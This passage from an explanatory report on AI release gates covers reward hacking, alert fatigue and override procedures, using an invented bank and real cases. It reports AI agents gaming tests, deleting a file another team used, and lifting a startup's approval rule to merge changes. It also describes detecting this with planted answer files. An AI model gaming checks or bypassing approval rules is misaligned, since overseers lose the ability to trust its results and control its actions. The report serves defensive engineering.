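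*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a related form of cheating, in which an agent solves a test using information it would not have in a realistic setting. The bank would allow such cheating if it left the file of expected answers where the agent could read it.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the worst result, 62.8%, was for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's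 models differ so much that a company can't judge an agent by its developer.

These figures don't measure how often an agent would cheat on a release gate, because Gray Swan's definition includes both tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using.

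An experiment by Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, comes closer to the bank's situation. Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which is roughly how a gate works, and 33% cheated in the first round. Cheating also spread, with 94% of agents cheating after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted and 34% cheating after they saw an AI reviewer reject one. If the bank's agents can read earlier proposed changes, they may learn how to cheat from attempts the gate blocked.

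Evidence from everyday use is weaker. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, 45 of which involve tampering with tests. The reports are unverified, a language model sorted them into categories, and nobody knows how many uses went unreported. They show that people have complained of the problem outside experiments, but not how common it is.

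The most useful precaution is to prevent the agent from editing the gate's test cases, thresholds or scoring code. Keeping some cases secret matters even more with an agent than with people, because an agent can make dozens of attempts in an afternoon. After a repair, the bank can reword the five failed questions and run them again. If the assistant passes the original wordings but fails the new ones, the repair worked only for the original wordings and did not fix the underlying fault.

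The bank can also test the agent itself. Human reviewers and judge models can both miss cheating, so Efroni's method builds tasks with loopholes whose use a program can reliably detect. The bank could leave a fake file of expected answers in the agent's workspace and record whether the agent opens it. This would catch only one way of cheating, but it would take very little work.

### When the gate itself is faulty

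The fourth premise, that the gate's own software works, failed in a case that had nothing to do with language models. 

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor monitors computers for attacks, and the company regularly sends it small updates that describe new attack techniques. A program called the Content Validator acts as a gate by checking each update before release.

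CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains that the sensor expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21. The mismatch made the sensor read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. The validator should have stopped the update, but CrowdStrike found that a bug had let it through. Ten days later, about 99% of sensors of the affected type were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

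In March, CrowdStrike stress-tested this type of update on a variety of operating systems, and the four updates of this type that it released in March and April all worked. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike released the July update on the strength of the March testing. The tests and earlier releases gave CrowdStrike some grounds for confidence, but they showed only that good updates worked, not that the validator would stop a bad one.

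The bank's gate has the same weakness, because a gate that passes everything gives the same results as a working one during a run of good releases. A long run of passes can even be a warning sign. Under the bank's earlier assumptions, a working gate would pass a little under 60% of new versions on the first attempt, so ten such passes in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. A team that saw ten should check the gate before treating them as good news.

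The bank can check directly by giving the gate something it should block. It can keep one old version with a known fault for each of its four groups and submit all four whenever someone changes the gate's software, its judge or its scoring rules. If any of them passes, the bank stops trusting the gate until someone finds out why. This check would miss a bug that affects only faults unlike the four stored ones, which is roughly what happened to CrowdStrike.

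### What a limited gate still catches

A gate can be worth having even if it doesn't prove that a release is safe. In the bank's example, the suite covers only half of the bad versions. Of 20 new versions, four would be bad, and the gate would stop about two of them. The rest would reach customers, as they would without a gate.

Gates should work best against faults that have happened before. Pandey recommends turning every incident in live use into new test cases, "so the same failure can never ship twice". This can be true of ordinary software. CrowdStrike states that its July fault can no longer recur, and a program can count input fields without error. But the promise is too strong for a language model, because a test case covers only one wording, and a version that mishandles that wording in 5% of runs will pass a single run 95% of the time. OpenAI's sycophancy evaluations make another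 release like the GPT-4o update less likely, but they can't rule one out.

The evidence that gates catch known regressions is encouraging but limited. Maiorano's ticket-routing gate and Chawla and Koul's replays caught every fault they were built to catch, but the researchers had created those faults, so the results show that a gate can catch a fault its designers know how to describe. The marketing assistant's two blocked runs and the regressions at Uber came from real development, but neither account shows how often a gate misses a regression. Pandey, a practitioner with nearly two decades of experience, writes that a one-page audit of six gates has saved more launches than any model upgrade, but gives no figures.

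A company can collect better evidence from its own releases. Whenever the gate blocks a version, someone reads the failed outputs and records whether the fault was real. If a fault reaches customers, someone records whether the suite had a case for it and, if so, why the version passed. After a year, the bank would know how many real faults its gate had stopped and which of the four premises had failed each time it missed one.

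## False blocks and alert fatigue

Somebody has to read the failed outputs to learn which blocks were justified, and people tend to stop reading when most blocks turn out to be false. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to warnings that follows many false or unimportant ones. Much of the research on it comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, describes fatigue as a change in both behaviour and thinking, in which people override more warnings and react by habit instead of weighing each one. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* adds that clinicians who override by habit also overlook the true alerts.

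Dismissing most warnings can also be sensible when few of them are relevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* checked the medical records behind 382 drug alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all 382 would have been right about 93% of the time. The study deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share would probably be higher in an ordinary sample.

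A high override rate therefore doesn't prove fatigue. A better sign is that people treat real warnings the same as false ones. If the invented bank's engineers press "retry" within seconds whether a failure is real or false, they have stopped reading the gate's results. If they spend ten minutes on a real failure and two on a false one, they still read the results, even though they distrust the gate.

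### Why most blocks can be false

Suppose the bank's engineers produce 1,000 builds (new versions of the assistant) in a year, most of them small edits, and 20 are bad. The gate catches 90% of the bad builds and blocks 5% of the good ones.

| | Bad builds | Good builds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |

Only 18 of the 67 blocks, about 27%, are real. An engineer who blames the gate for a block will be right nearly three times in four, even though the gate makes few mistakes on either kind of build. In general, if a share $b$ of builds is bad, and the gate blocks a share $t$ of the bad builds and a share $f$ of the good ones, the share of blocks that are real is

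$$\frac{b\,t}{b\,t + (1-b)\,f}$$

Making the gate more sensitive would hardly raise the share of its blocks that are real. Even if it caught all 20 bad builds, that share would be 29%. Halving the false-block rate to 2.5% instead would raise it to 42%. The rate of bad builds matters even more. Earlier examples assumed that one in five new model versions was bad, and at that rate 82% of the same gate's blocks would be real. Engineers could reasonably trust a block more after the provider changes the model than after a colleague changes a sentence in the prompt.

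Adding checks makes the problem worse. If a good build must pass $k$ independent checks, each with a false-block rate of $f$, the chance that at least one blocks it is $1-(1-f)^k$. With 20 checks at 2% each, that is 33%. The bank's gate would block about 326 of its 980 good builds, and even if it caught every bad build, only about 6% of its blocks would be of bad builds. To keep the combined false-block rate at 5%, each check could wrongly block only about one good build in 390.

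Real checks are rarely independent. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that unreliable tests often fail together from a shared cause. An outage at the bank's judge, for example, might cause ten checks to fail in one build. Because such failures fall in the same build, fewer builds would stop than the formula predicts, and one repair could clear several failures.

A gate can be worth having even if most of its blocks are false. We assumed earlier that a false block costs the bank $10,000 and a false pass costs it $150,000. At those costs, the 49 false blocks cost $490,000, and the 18 true blocks prevent $2.7 million in losses. But if alert fatigue leads engineers to override four of the true blocks, the bank loses $600,000, which is more than all the false blocks cost.

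### Warnings that people can ignore

The best evidence from machine learning comes from *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of 18 engineers responsible for models in live use. Many of them set an alert on every input and output of a model, so something was nearly always out of bounds. The false alarms led to fatigue, and people silenced alerts that might have revealed a real drop in performance. One engineer who worked on recommender systems ignored most alerts, said about 90% needed no immediate action, and could recall only one critical alert in years.

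The later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), uses the same 18 interviews and adds that experienced engineers preferred to filter alerts themselves rather than silence them. Someone who knows a system's usual false alarms can learn from a change in their pattern. One team had newcomers shadow a colleague until they could do this too. One engineer said nobody knew how to set alert thresholds. These findings are based on a small group's recollections, recorded in 2021 and 2022, and concern monitoring live models rather than gates.

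Hospital studies are larger, and reviewers have checked whether doctors were right to dismiss the alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. The range was 63–100% for allergy alerts and 0–95% for alerts about drug combinations, so an overall override rate is a poor guide to any particular alert.

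*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 alerts about drug combinations from 2009 to 2011. Prescribers accepted 40% of them. The researchers sampled 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 68% appropriate. The rest included combinations that could damage the heart or cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, even though the hospitals had screened the alerts to limit unimportant ones.

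Software developers have similar trouble with static analysis tools, which look for faults in code without running it. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) reviews research on the tools that look for security faults and finds that over two-thirds of the papers report false positives as a recurring problem. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that 328 of 433 alarms at Tencent, or 76%, were false. The share exceeds 90% when it includes the cases that the researchers discarded for lack of context. The high rate is partly deliberate, because companies like Tencent set their tools to miss as few faults as possible.

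Some warnings are correct but too minor to act on. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a week in May 2009 when hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from the tool FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%.

Google now counts any finding that developers see and don't act on as an "effective false positive", whether or not the tool was right. Its Tricorder system shows findings during code review, with buttons marked "Please fix" and "Not useful". If an analysis's "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of its "Please fix" clicks, the Tricorder team disables it until its author improves it. Google describes its original choice of the 10% limit as "somewhat" arbitrary. In January 2018, developers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

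Measuring false alarms by whether developers find a warning useful works well for everyday code quality, but it counts a correct warning as a false alarm when developers don't understand it. At Google, someone complained about once a week about a text-formatting check that was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team reworded the message. An engineer could similarly dismiss a safety check's warning about a real harm as "not useful" because the message explained it badly.

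Whether developers act on an alert depends on its timing as well as its accuracy. Facebook's tool Infer first checked the company's Android code every night, according to the 2019 paper *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*. The Infer team assigned 20–30 of the issues to developers, who acted on almost none. The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported. The analysis was the same in both cases, and the team believed its false-positive rate was below 20%. Developers said the nightly issues interrupted their work and were often unrelated to it. Faults in fresh code may also be easier to fix than old ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

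### What changes when a check can block

Engineers cannot ignore a gate that blocks, because they have to fix the fault, retry the run or get an override. Google's developers ignored compiler warnings, so Google turned those checks into errors that stop the build. It allows a check to stop the build only if the check produces no effective false positives.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of intervention at a Shanghai hospital. In 2024 the hospital's software flagged 123,914 prescriptions as irrational. Reminders, which doctors could dismiss, stopped 1% of the prescriptions they covered. Warnings, which required a revision or a written reason, stopped 54%, and mandatory blocks stopped 97%. The hospital applied different rules at each level, so the rules may explain part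 of the difference, and some of the stopped prescriptions may have been appropriate.

A randomised trial in 2006 and 2007 also found that blocking works but can do harm. Doctors who tried to combine the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic got either the usual alert or a near-total block. Penn Medicine reports that the block produced the desired response 57% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the alert. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because the block had delayed drugs that four patients needed, though none came to harm. A false block at the bank could similarly delay an urgent fix.

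The same base-rate calculation applies to blocks and warnings, but the signs of fatigue differ. Engineers who no longer trust a gate will retry without reading the results or copy the same reason into every override. At the Shanghai hospital, 97% of the flagged prescriptions with a written reason went out anyway. The bank should track how often engineers retry and how soon after a failure they ask for an override.

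Facebook's experience also applies to the bank. The pre-merge gate reports to the engineer who has just made the change, while the nightly run produces a list of failures that may have no clear owner. Unless someone is assigned to read that list each morning, the bank's engineers will probably respond to it as Facebook's did to Infer's.

### Retries and muted tests

Retrying is usually the quickest way past a block, and in ordinary software it often works. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, studied 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers reran 52,610 builds, about 1% of the total, and 68% of these both passed and failed with no change to the code. This doesn't mean two-thirds of all failures are false, because developers rerun the builds they already suspect. Retrying also takes time. The median wait for a final result was two hours for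 rerun builds and two minutes for the rest.

Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reports that 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. A typical project needed all of its roughly 1,000 tests to pass, so it could expect around 15 false failures per attempt. When a test went from passing to failing, the test was flaky 84% of the time. Micco writes that, as a result, developers often ignored real failures in flaky tests.

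Google let developers mark a test as flaky, so that it counted as failed only after three failures in a row. A separate tool removed the flakiest tests from the gate and filed a bug report for each. Micco acknowledges that removing a test can hide a real fault.

*The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) examined this problem in Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome. Methods for predicting flaky tests reached a precision of 99.2%, yet a team that relied on them to dismiss failures would have missed about 76% of the faults that new changes introduced. Flaky tests revealed more than a third of those faults, since a test that sometimes fails for no clear reason can still detect a real fault. Muting a flaky test is even riskier when the inconsistent results come from the assistant being tested.

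Retrying does not help when the failure is real but comes from someone else's change. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) distinguishes this problem from flakiness. If the bank's loans team puts a wrong fee into the policy documents, the gate blocks an engineer who has edited only the card instructions. The block is correct because the artifact would misinform customers, but it looks like another false alarm to the engineer.

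### Trial periods and severity tiers

A company can first run a new check in advisory mode, which reports failures without blocking. Google's compiler team runs each new check over all the company's code and fixes the existing problems before the check can stop a build. The bank can similarly start by running a new check on old versions whose faults it already knows.

A trial on new builds takes longer. By the rule of thumb for runs with no failures, the bank needs about 150 good builds without a false block to show that a check's false-block rate is below 2%. About three bad builds would arrive in that time, and the check could not stop them because its results would only be advisory. The Shanghai reminders suggest that few engineers would act on such results, so one person should read every failure during the trial. The trial also needs an end date, or the check may never start blocking.

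Severity tiers permanently designate some checks as blocking and others as advisory. Google reserves blocking for checks that are practically never wrong. Facebook tolerates more false alarms about security and privacy than about other faults, because missing a security or privacy fault does more damage. A safety gate should follow Facebook's reasoning. At the bank's assumed costs, a check can be worth blocking on even if only one in ten of its blocks catches a real fault, but a check on the assistant's tone is probably not worth blocking on at all.

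Blocks are also easier to accept when they are rare. TechTarget, reporting on a review of mandatory blocks in hospitals, mentions a study that attributed their good reception to their low frequency. There is otherwise little evidence for tiers, since the July 2026 review of hospital alerts found only single-site studies showing that tiers are feasible. Most faults in the advisory tier will still reach customers, so a team that moves a noisy safety check down a tier to reduce interruptions has nearly disabled it.

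### Owners and budgets for false blocks

Each check needs a named owner who investigates its failures, repairs it when it is wrong and passes real faults to whoever can fix them. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) cites a study in which developers dealt with many more scanner findings on projects that had a dedicated security engineer or a security "champion", though the teams on those projects may simply care more about security. An owner can also keep track of what a check's limits mean. Several engineers told Shankar and colleagues that when a colleague left, nobody could interpret the limits that person had set. Owning a check takes staff time. An owner who hears only about false blocks will be tempted to loosen the check, so that person should also answer for the faults it misses.

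A false-block budget sets how many false blocks a company will tolerate before someone has to act. One such budget, Google's 10% rule, would shut down the gate in the example above because 73% of its blocks are false, even though it catches 18 of 20 bad builds. With bad builds this rare, the gate could wrongly block only one of the 980 good builds and stay under 10%. A fairer budget for a safety gate would limit the share of good builds it blocks, perhaps to 2%. If the gate exceeded that limit, its owner would have to repair the check, but the gate would keep blocking in the meantime.

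Even this budget can cost more than it saves. Suppose the owner meets it by loosening the threshold, and the gate then catches 16 bad builds instead of 18. The bank saves $290,000 by avoiding about 29 false blocks but loses $300,000 on two more false passes. Better test cases or a more accurate judge could reduce false blocks without that loss, but they take more work.

People waiting for a release should not judge whether a block on it was false. The same 2026 survey cites research at Microsoft in which developers said they would accept some missed faults in exchange for far fewer false alarms. That preference is reasonable for someone writing code, but at the bank, customers would bear most of the harm from missed faults.

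### Retiring checks and exceptions

A check that never fails takes time to run but causes no fatigue. It may be useless, or it may guard against a fault that hasn't happened yet. Before retiring the check, the bank can submit a version with the fault it is supposed to catch. If the check misses the fault, its owner should repair or remove the check. If the check catches the fault and the harm would be serious, the bank can keep the check and perhaps run it only before promotion.

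A check that often reports failures and has never been right is a better candidate for retirement, but its purpose may still be sound. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert meant to help nurses identify suicidal patients. The alert relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list, rather than the reason for the current admission. Correcting the trigger addresses the unnecessary interruptions while keeping the protection that deleting the alert would have removed.

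More often, teams keep a noisy check and add exceptions to it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) followed a public collection of security detection rules over nine years. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force three years later. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the collection's only protection against a particular method of attack. Teams make someone responsible for adding exceptions when false alarms appear, but not for removing them later.

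The bank can give every exception an expiry date, after which the check applies in full again unless its owner renews the exception. This will bring back some false blocks, and the owner will learn from each one that the exception is still needed.

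## Overrides, exceptions and emergency releases

An override is a recorded decision to release an artifact that failed a gate. It applies only to that release, so the next version must still pass the same check. An exception weakens a check for every release until the exception expires. OpenAI's launch of the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts was not an override in this sense, because the update had not failed any gate.

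### Other ways past a failed gate

| Act | What happens | What the release record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A named person releases one failed artifact | Failed, released anyway |
| Time-limited exception | A check ignores a known problem until a set date | Passed, with an exception listed |
| Emergency release | The company skips or postpones some steps to stop harm in live use | Steps missing or completed afterwards |
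| Lowered threshold | The same score now counts as a pass | Passed |
| Deleted or edited test | The failing case disappears or expects a different answer | Passed |
| Repeated reruns | The team runs the suite until it passes | Passed, unless the system keeps every attempt |

An auditor can find overrides by listing every release that failed the gate and still went live. That list will miss releases that passed because someone lowered a threshold or edited a test, or because a rerun passed by chance. The auditor has to compare the gate's files from one release to the next to find changed thresholds and tests, and needs the result of every attempt to find reruns. GitHub's API returns only the latest attempt by default.

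*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) is a study of 12 weeks of code changes at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where AI agents do much of the work. Manji is the startup's technical lead. On October 1, after someone reran a failed job, a script read the wrong status and merged four changes that it recorded as passing. Three had failed the required test, and the test had not started on the fourth before the merge. Nobody had meant to hide anything, but the log did not distinguish these four changes from ones that had passed.

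Editing a test can also be right. The invented bank had to correct its mislabelled card-freeze cases, which would otherwise have blocked good versions indefinitely. To allow such repairs, the bank can treat any change to a check's threshold or test as an override request while that check is blocking a release. Whoever approves overrides then has to approve the change, and the bank has to run the current version against the edited test too.

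### A leak, and a repair that fails on tone

Suppose the bank discovers that its assistant sometimes tells one holder of a joint account the balance of the other holder's private savings. This happens in about one conversation in 1,000, or 20 a day. Within two hours, engineers have a fix that stops the model from receiving records the customer isn't allowed to see. The new artifact passes all four groups of safety tests. But someone has also set a tone check to block releases, and the artifact fails it because five of the 50 replies tested are too curt and the limit is two.

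Rolling back wouldn't help the bank, because the previous version has the same fault. Correcting the tone and rerunning everything would take about 18 hours, until the next morning, and the leak would expose roughly 15 more customers in that time. Switching the assistant off would stop the leak immediately, but customers would have to wait on the phone to freeze stolen cards.

The gate correctly failed the new version, which is too curt. But it compared that version with a threshold, not with the version customers are using now, which has a much worse fault. An override is justified provided that somebody has read the five failed replies, because one of them could show a problem beyond tone, such as a refusal to freeze a stolen card.

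The bank could avoid this conflict by making the tone check advisory, and it probably should. That wouldn't help if the repair stopped the leak but wrongly froze three cards in 200 cases. Both checks would then concern safety, and someone would have to decide which harm was worse.

### Whether to allow overrides at all

The argument for forbidding overrides is that people ask for them under pressure, when they are likely to judge risks badly, whereas the company set its thresholds earlier, with time to think about the consequences. The company can also safely repair the new version, go back to the old one or switch the service off instead. If all of this is true, overrides only add releases the company would have refused on reflection.

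Deadline pressure is a good reason to keep the decision away from the person who wants the release, but a colleague who isn't under that pressure can still make it. The claim about thresholds is weaker, because the bank set its tone limit with ordinary releases in mind and didn't consider whether a curt reply is worse than a leak. It could write a rule for that case now, but it can't write one for every conflict in advance.

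Most of the argument depends on having a safe alternative, which usually exists. If the bank's assistant only answered general questions, switching it off overnight would be better than overriding a gate. Every override request should therefore explain why neither a rollback nor a shutdown would be enough.

Supporters of recorded overrides argue that gates sometimes block urgently needed releases, as in the bank's case. They also argue that engineers who have no official way past a gate will bypass it unofficially, and that a company can examine a recorded override more easily than a hidden one.

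The startup Bashi AI required someone other than the author to approve each change, and its records show that it extended this rule to administrators on September 25, 2026. About an hour later, an AI agent lifted the restriction, and the agent and its helpers merged nine changes before restoring it. On September 29, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later.

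The next day, the startup recorded an emergency change, which gave the team an official way to bypass the rule. Over the next three days, the team used this procedure to make 16 merges into the main or live code without prior approval. From October 3, the rule stayed on, and all 263 merges into the main branch (excluding those by an automatic updating tool) had prior approval and a passing check. The official procedure therefore didn't reduce the number of bypasses, and ending it didn't lead to more tampering with the rule. The comparison is rough because the urgent security work may have ended by then.

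For 71 of those 263 merges, the only approval was one that an agent submitted through Manji's account. Manji describes this as the intended workflow. But no record shows whether Manji or the agent made each decision, so these approvals met the rule but don't show that a person looked at the change.

There is better evidence that records help. Of the 17 merges that broke the startup's rule, 13 got an approval afterwards and four never did, and Manji could count both groups because the records survived. The case for allowing overrides is stronger than the case against, mainly because of situations like the bank's leak, and it doesn't depend on people always getting round a strict gate.

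### Normalization of deviance

Overrides can gradually weaken a rule even when they are properly recorded. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book about the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of the book, Vaughan set out to refute the usual explanation that NASA's managers had knowingly overridden the engineers' objections under schedule and budget pressure.

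Engineers had found damage to the O-rings, seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, after earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they added a heat-resistant putty, and NASA came to accept the problem because the shuttle kept returning. The University of Chicago Press quotes Vaughan as saying that after each case of damage, the deviation was "redefined as an acceptable risk". Reviewers compared the new damage with what the last review had accepted, so the standard shifted without anyone deciding to change it. Vaughan says in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can come to seem normal to insiders.

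NASA's acceptances were official and followed a review of the evidence, so keeping a record is not enough to prevent the drift. Suppose the bank overrides its gate for a version with three unauthorised card freezes, one over the limit of two. The next team cites that decision and asks to release a version with four. After five such overrides, the bank is releasing versions with seven, a failure rate of 3.5%, though the written limit has not changed. Each request should state how far the version is from the original limit and list all earlier overrides of the same check. After a third override of the same check within a few months, the bank should either repair the cause or change the limit openly.

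In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Willison worries that nobody will take the risk seriously until an attack does major, visible economic harm. The argument is an analogy and not a measurement, but the same mistake is easy to make after an override. A bank with 20,000 conversations a day will soon notice a common fault, but it may see no sign of a rare one for months and take that as evidence that the override was safe.

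### How often people bypass checks

There appear to be no published override rates for safety gates on AI models. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software, where the checks are usually simpler and failures are often easier to interpret.

Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022), in *Why secret detection tools are not enough*, studied a large software company whose tool blocks code that seems to contain a secret, such as a password or access key. Developers could bypass a block without approval by adding a special phrase. Over a year, they bypassed 51.4% of the blocks, 44.2% with a one-time bypass and 7.2% with a permanent one. Bypassing was also less work, since a one-time bypass took 2.6 attempts on average and removing a secret took 6.6.

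The researchers then surveyed developers who had just bypassed a block, and 113 replied. About half blamed the tool, mostly because the flagged item wasn't a real secret. Another 14% said the secret was real but they would not remove it, often because it protected nothing important or belonged to a prototype. Among those who planned to remove a secret later, some mentioned deadlines, but only 15 answers covered the reasons for delay. Nobody checked the developers' accounts. A fifth of the developers who had encountered a block were responsible for 85% of the exposed items, perhaps because of their habits or because their projects set off the tool more often.

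Developers may use "false positive" to describe several situations. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) examined about 700 warnings that developers of open-source Java projects had switched off. Only 4–5% were mistakes by the tool. In 61–68% of cases, the tool had correctly matched its target pattern but the code needed no change, and in 27–34% the warning identified a real problem that the developers had left unfixed. An override form that offers "false positive" as a reason should make people specify which of these they mean.

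Suppressed warnings also tend to stay suppressed. In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that 50.8% of the suppressions in ten Python projects no longer hid anything. A leftover suppression can still hide a new fault that appears later in the same code. The study found 59 suppressions that may have done this, covering at least 184 later warnings.

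Developers often rerun failed builds even where a project discourages it. OpenStack, a group of open-source cloud-computing projects, asks developers in its guidelines not to rerun a failed build just to see if it fails again. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (Maipradit, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that developers reran the build without changing the code in 55% of the reviews where one had failed, and that 42% of the versions they reran eventually passed. Many of the original failures were probably false, but the passes alone don't show which.

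Projects sometimes merge changes that have failed automated checks. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 6,819 changes written by AI agents and accepted by open-source projects. The most active contributors merged 16.5% of theirs with failed checks and 11.2% with no checks. For other contributors, the figures were 20.0% and 19.1%. Not all of these merges were overrides, because a project may treat a check as optional or know that a failure is unrelated to the change.

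### A procedure for overrides

Any engineer on the team should be able to ask for an override, but the approver should come from outside the team and have no stake in the deadline. An AI agent may prepare the request but should not be able to approve it. At Bashi AI, agents used an account that could approve changes and switch off the approval rule. Manji found changes to the rule in the agents' logs, and agents had made all of them.

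GitHub's push protection, which blocks secrets much as the tool in Rahman and colleagues' study does, automatically creates much of the record of a bypass. According to GitHub's *About push protection*, each bypass creates an alert, an audit log entry and an email that gives the reason. A company that wants more control can require people to request a bypass first. According to GitHub's *About bypass requests for push protection*, that feature is limited to the organisation's owners, its security managers and people on a list set by the company.

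A developer who bypasses GitHub push protection chooses the reason, and this is a weak point because the reason determines whether the alert stays open. Microsoft's training page *Examine GitHub Push Protection* says that a bypassed secret still produces an alert that requires remediation. "I'll fix it later" does leave the alert open, but "It's a false positive" and "It's used in tests" close it immediately. The bank should keep every override open until a reviewer closes it.

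An override should cover one artifact and one failed check. When Bashi AI switched off enforcement to get around the approval rule, it also lost the protection that would have stopped the four changes that had no passing test. Overriding only the tone check leaves the bank's leak tests in force, which matters because engineers wrote the repair in a hurry.

The pipeline also has to enforce any conditions attached to an approval. An engineer at the startup approved two changes "with one precondition", but the platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the precondition being met. If the bank's approver requires extra monitoring, the release should wait until the monitoring is running.

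For the leak, a completed record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact | Assistant release 212, exact versions in its manifest |
| Failed check | Tone: 5 of 50 replies too curt, limit 2 |
| Other results | All four safety groups passed; no leak in 150 runs of new joint-account cases |
| Requested by | Engineer on call, 14:10 |
| Approved by | Duty risk manager, outside the team, 14:35 |
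| Reason | Failure is real but does less harm than delay; live version exposes about 20 customers a day |
| Alternatives rejected | Previous version has the same leak; a shutdown would stop customers freezing cards in the app |
| Failed outputs read | All five, by both people; no legitimate request refused |
| Scope | This artifact and the tone check only; all customers at once |
| Compensating measures | Staff read 200 joint-account conversations by the next evening; assistant goes offline if any shows a leak |
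| Expiry | 72 hours; after that, no other change to the assistant goes live until one passes the tone check |
| Review | Within a week, by someone who neither asked nor approved |

The release goes to all customers at once because a 5% canary would leave the other 95% with the leaking version. The expiry date needs thought, since the bank can't simply return to the old version after 72 hours. Holding back the team's other changes gives the team a reason to fix the tone without putting customers at risk. The reviewer should ask whether the override was right and whether the tone check should be able to block a release at all.

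### What override rates can tell

The share of blocks that people override is a poor measure of whether the overrides were right. In the earlier example, the bank's gate blocked 67 builds in a year, of which 49 were good and 18 were bad. Overriding all 49 false blocks and no others would give an override rate of 73% and do no harm, while overriding only seven of the correct blocks would give a rate of 10% and cost the bank about $1 million, at its assumed $150,000 for each false pass.

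Changes in the override rate are more informative than the rate itself. If overrides of one check suddenly double, the check may have broken or the team may be under new pressure, and someone should find out which. A fall is good news only if reruns, threshold changes and test edits haven't risen too, so the bank should count all four together.

The approvals also need monitoring. GitHub's *Metrics for push protection bypass requests* (2024) describes a page that shows the number of requests by status and the average time to review them. An approver who grants every request within a minute is probably not reading them. Neither figure shows whether the decisions were correct, which the bank can learn only from its later reviews.

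A run of overrides without an incident is also weaker evidence than it seems. If overrides cause harm independently of one another, the formula for test runs with no failures applies here too. The highest harm rate $p$ that 30 clean overrides still allow, at 95% confidence, is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

If one override in 20 caused harm, the bank would still have a 21% chance of seeing no incidents in 30 overrides. At the bank's assumed costs, releasing a version is worthwhile only if it has at most a 6.25% chance of being bad. The bank would need 47 overrides without an incident to show that its harm rate was below that.

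The calculation also assumes that the bank would have noticed any harm and that later overrides resemble earlier ones. Approvers tend to grant the requests that look safest, so a clean record is weak evidence that the refused requests would have been safe. If approvers become less strict because nothing has gone wrong, the next 30 overrides will be riskier than the previous 30.

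## Proving that the tested model is the deployed model

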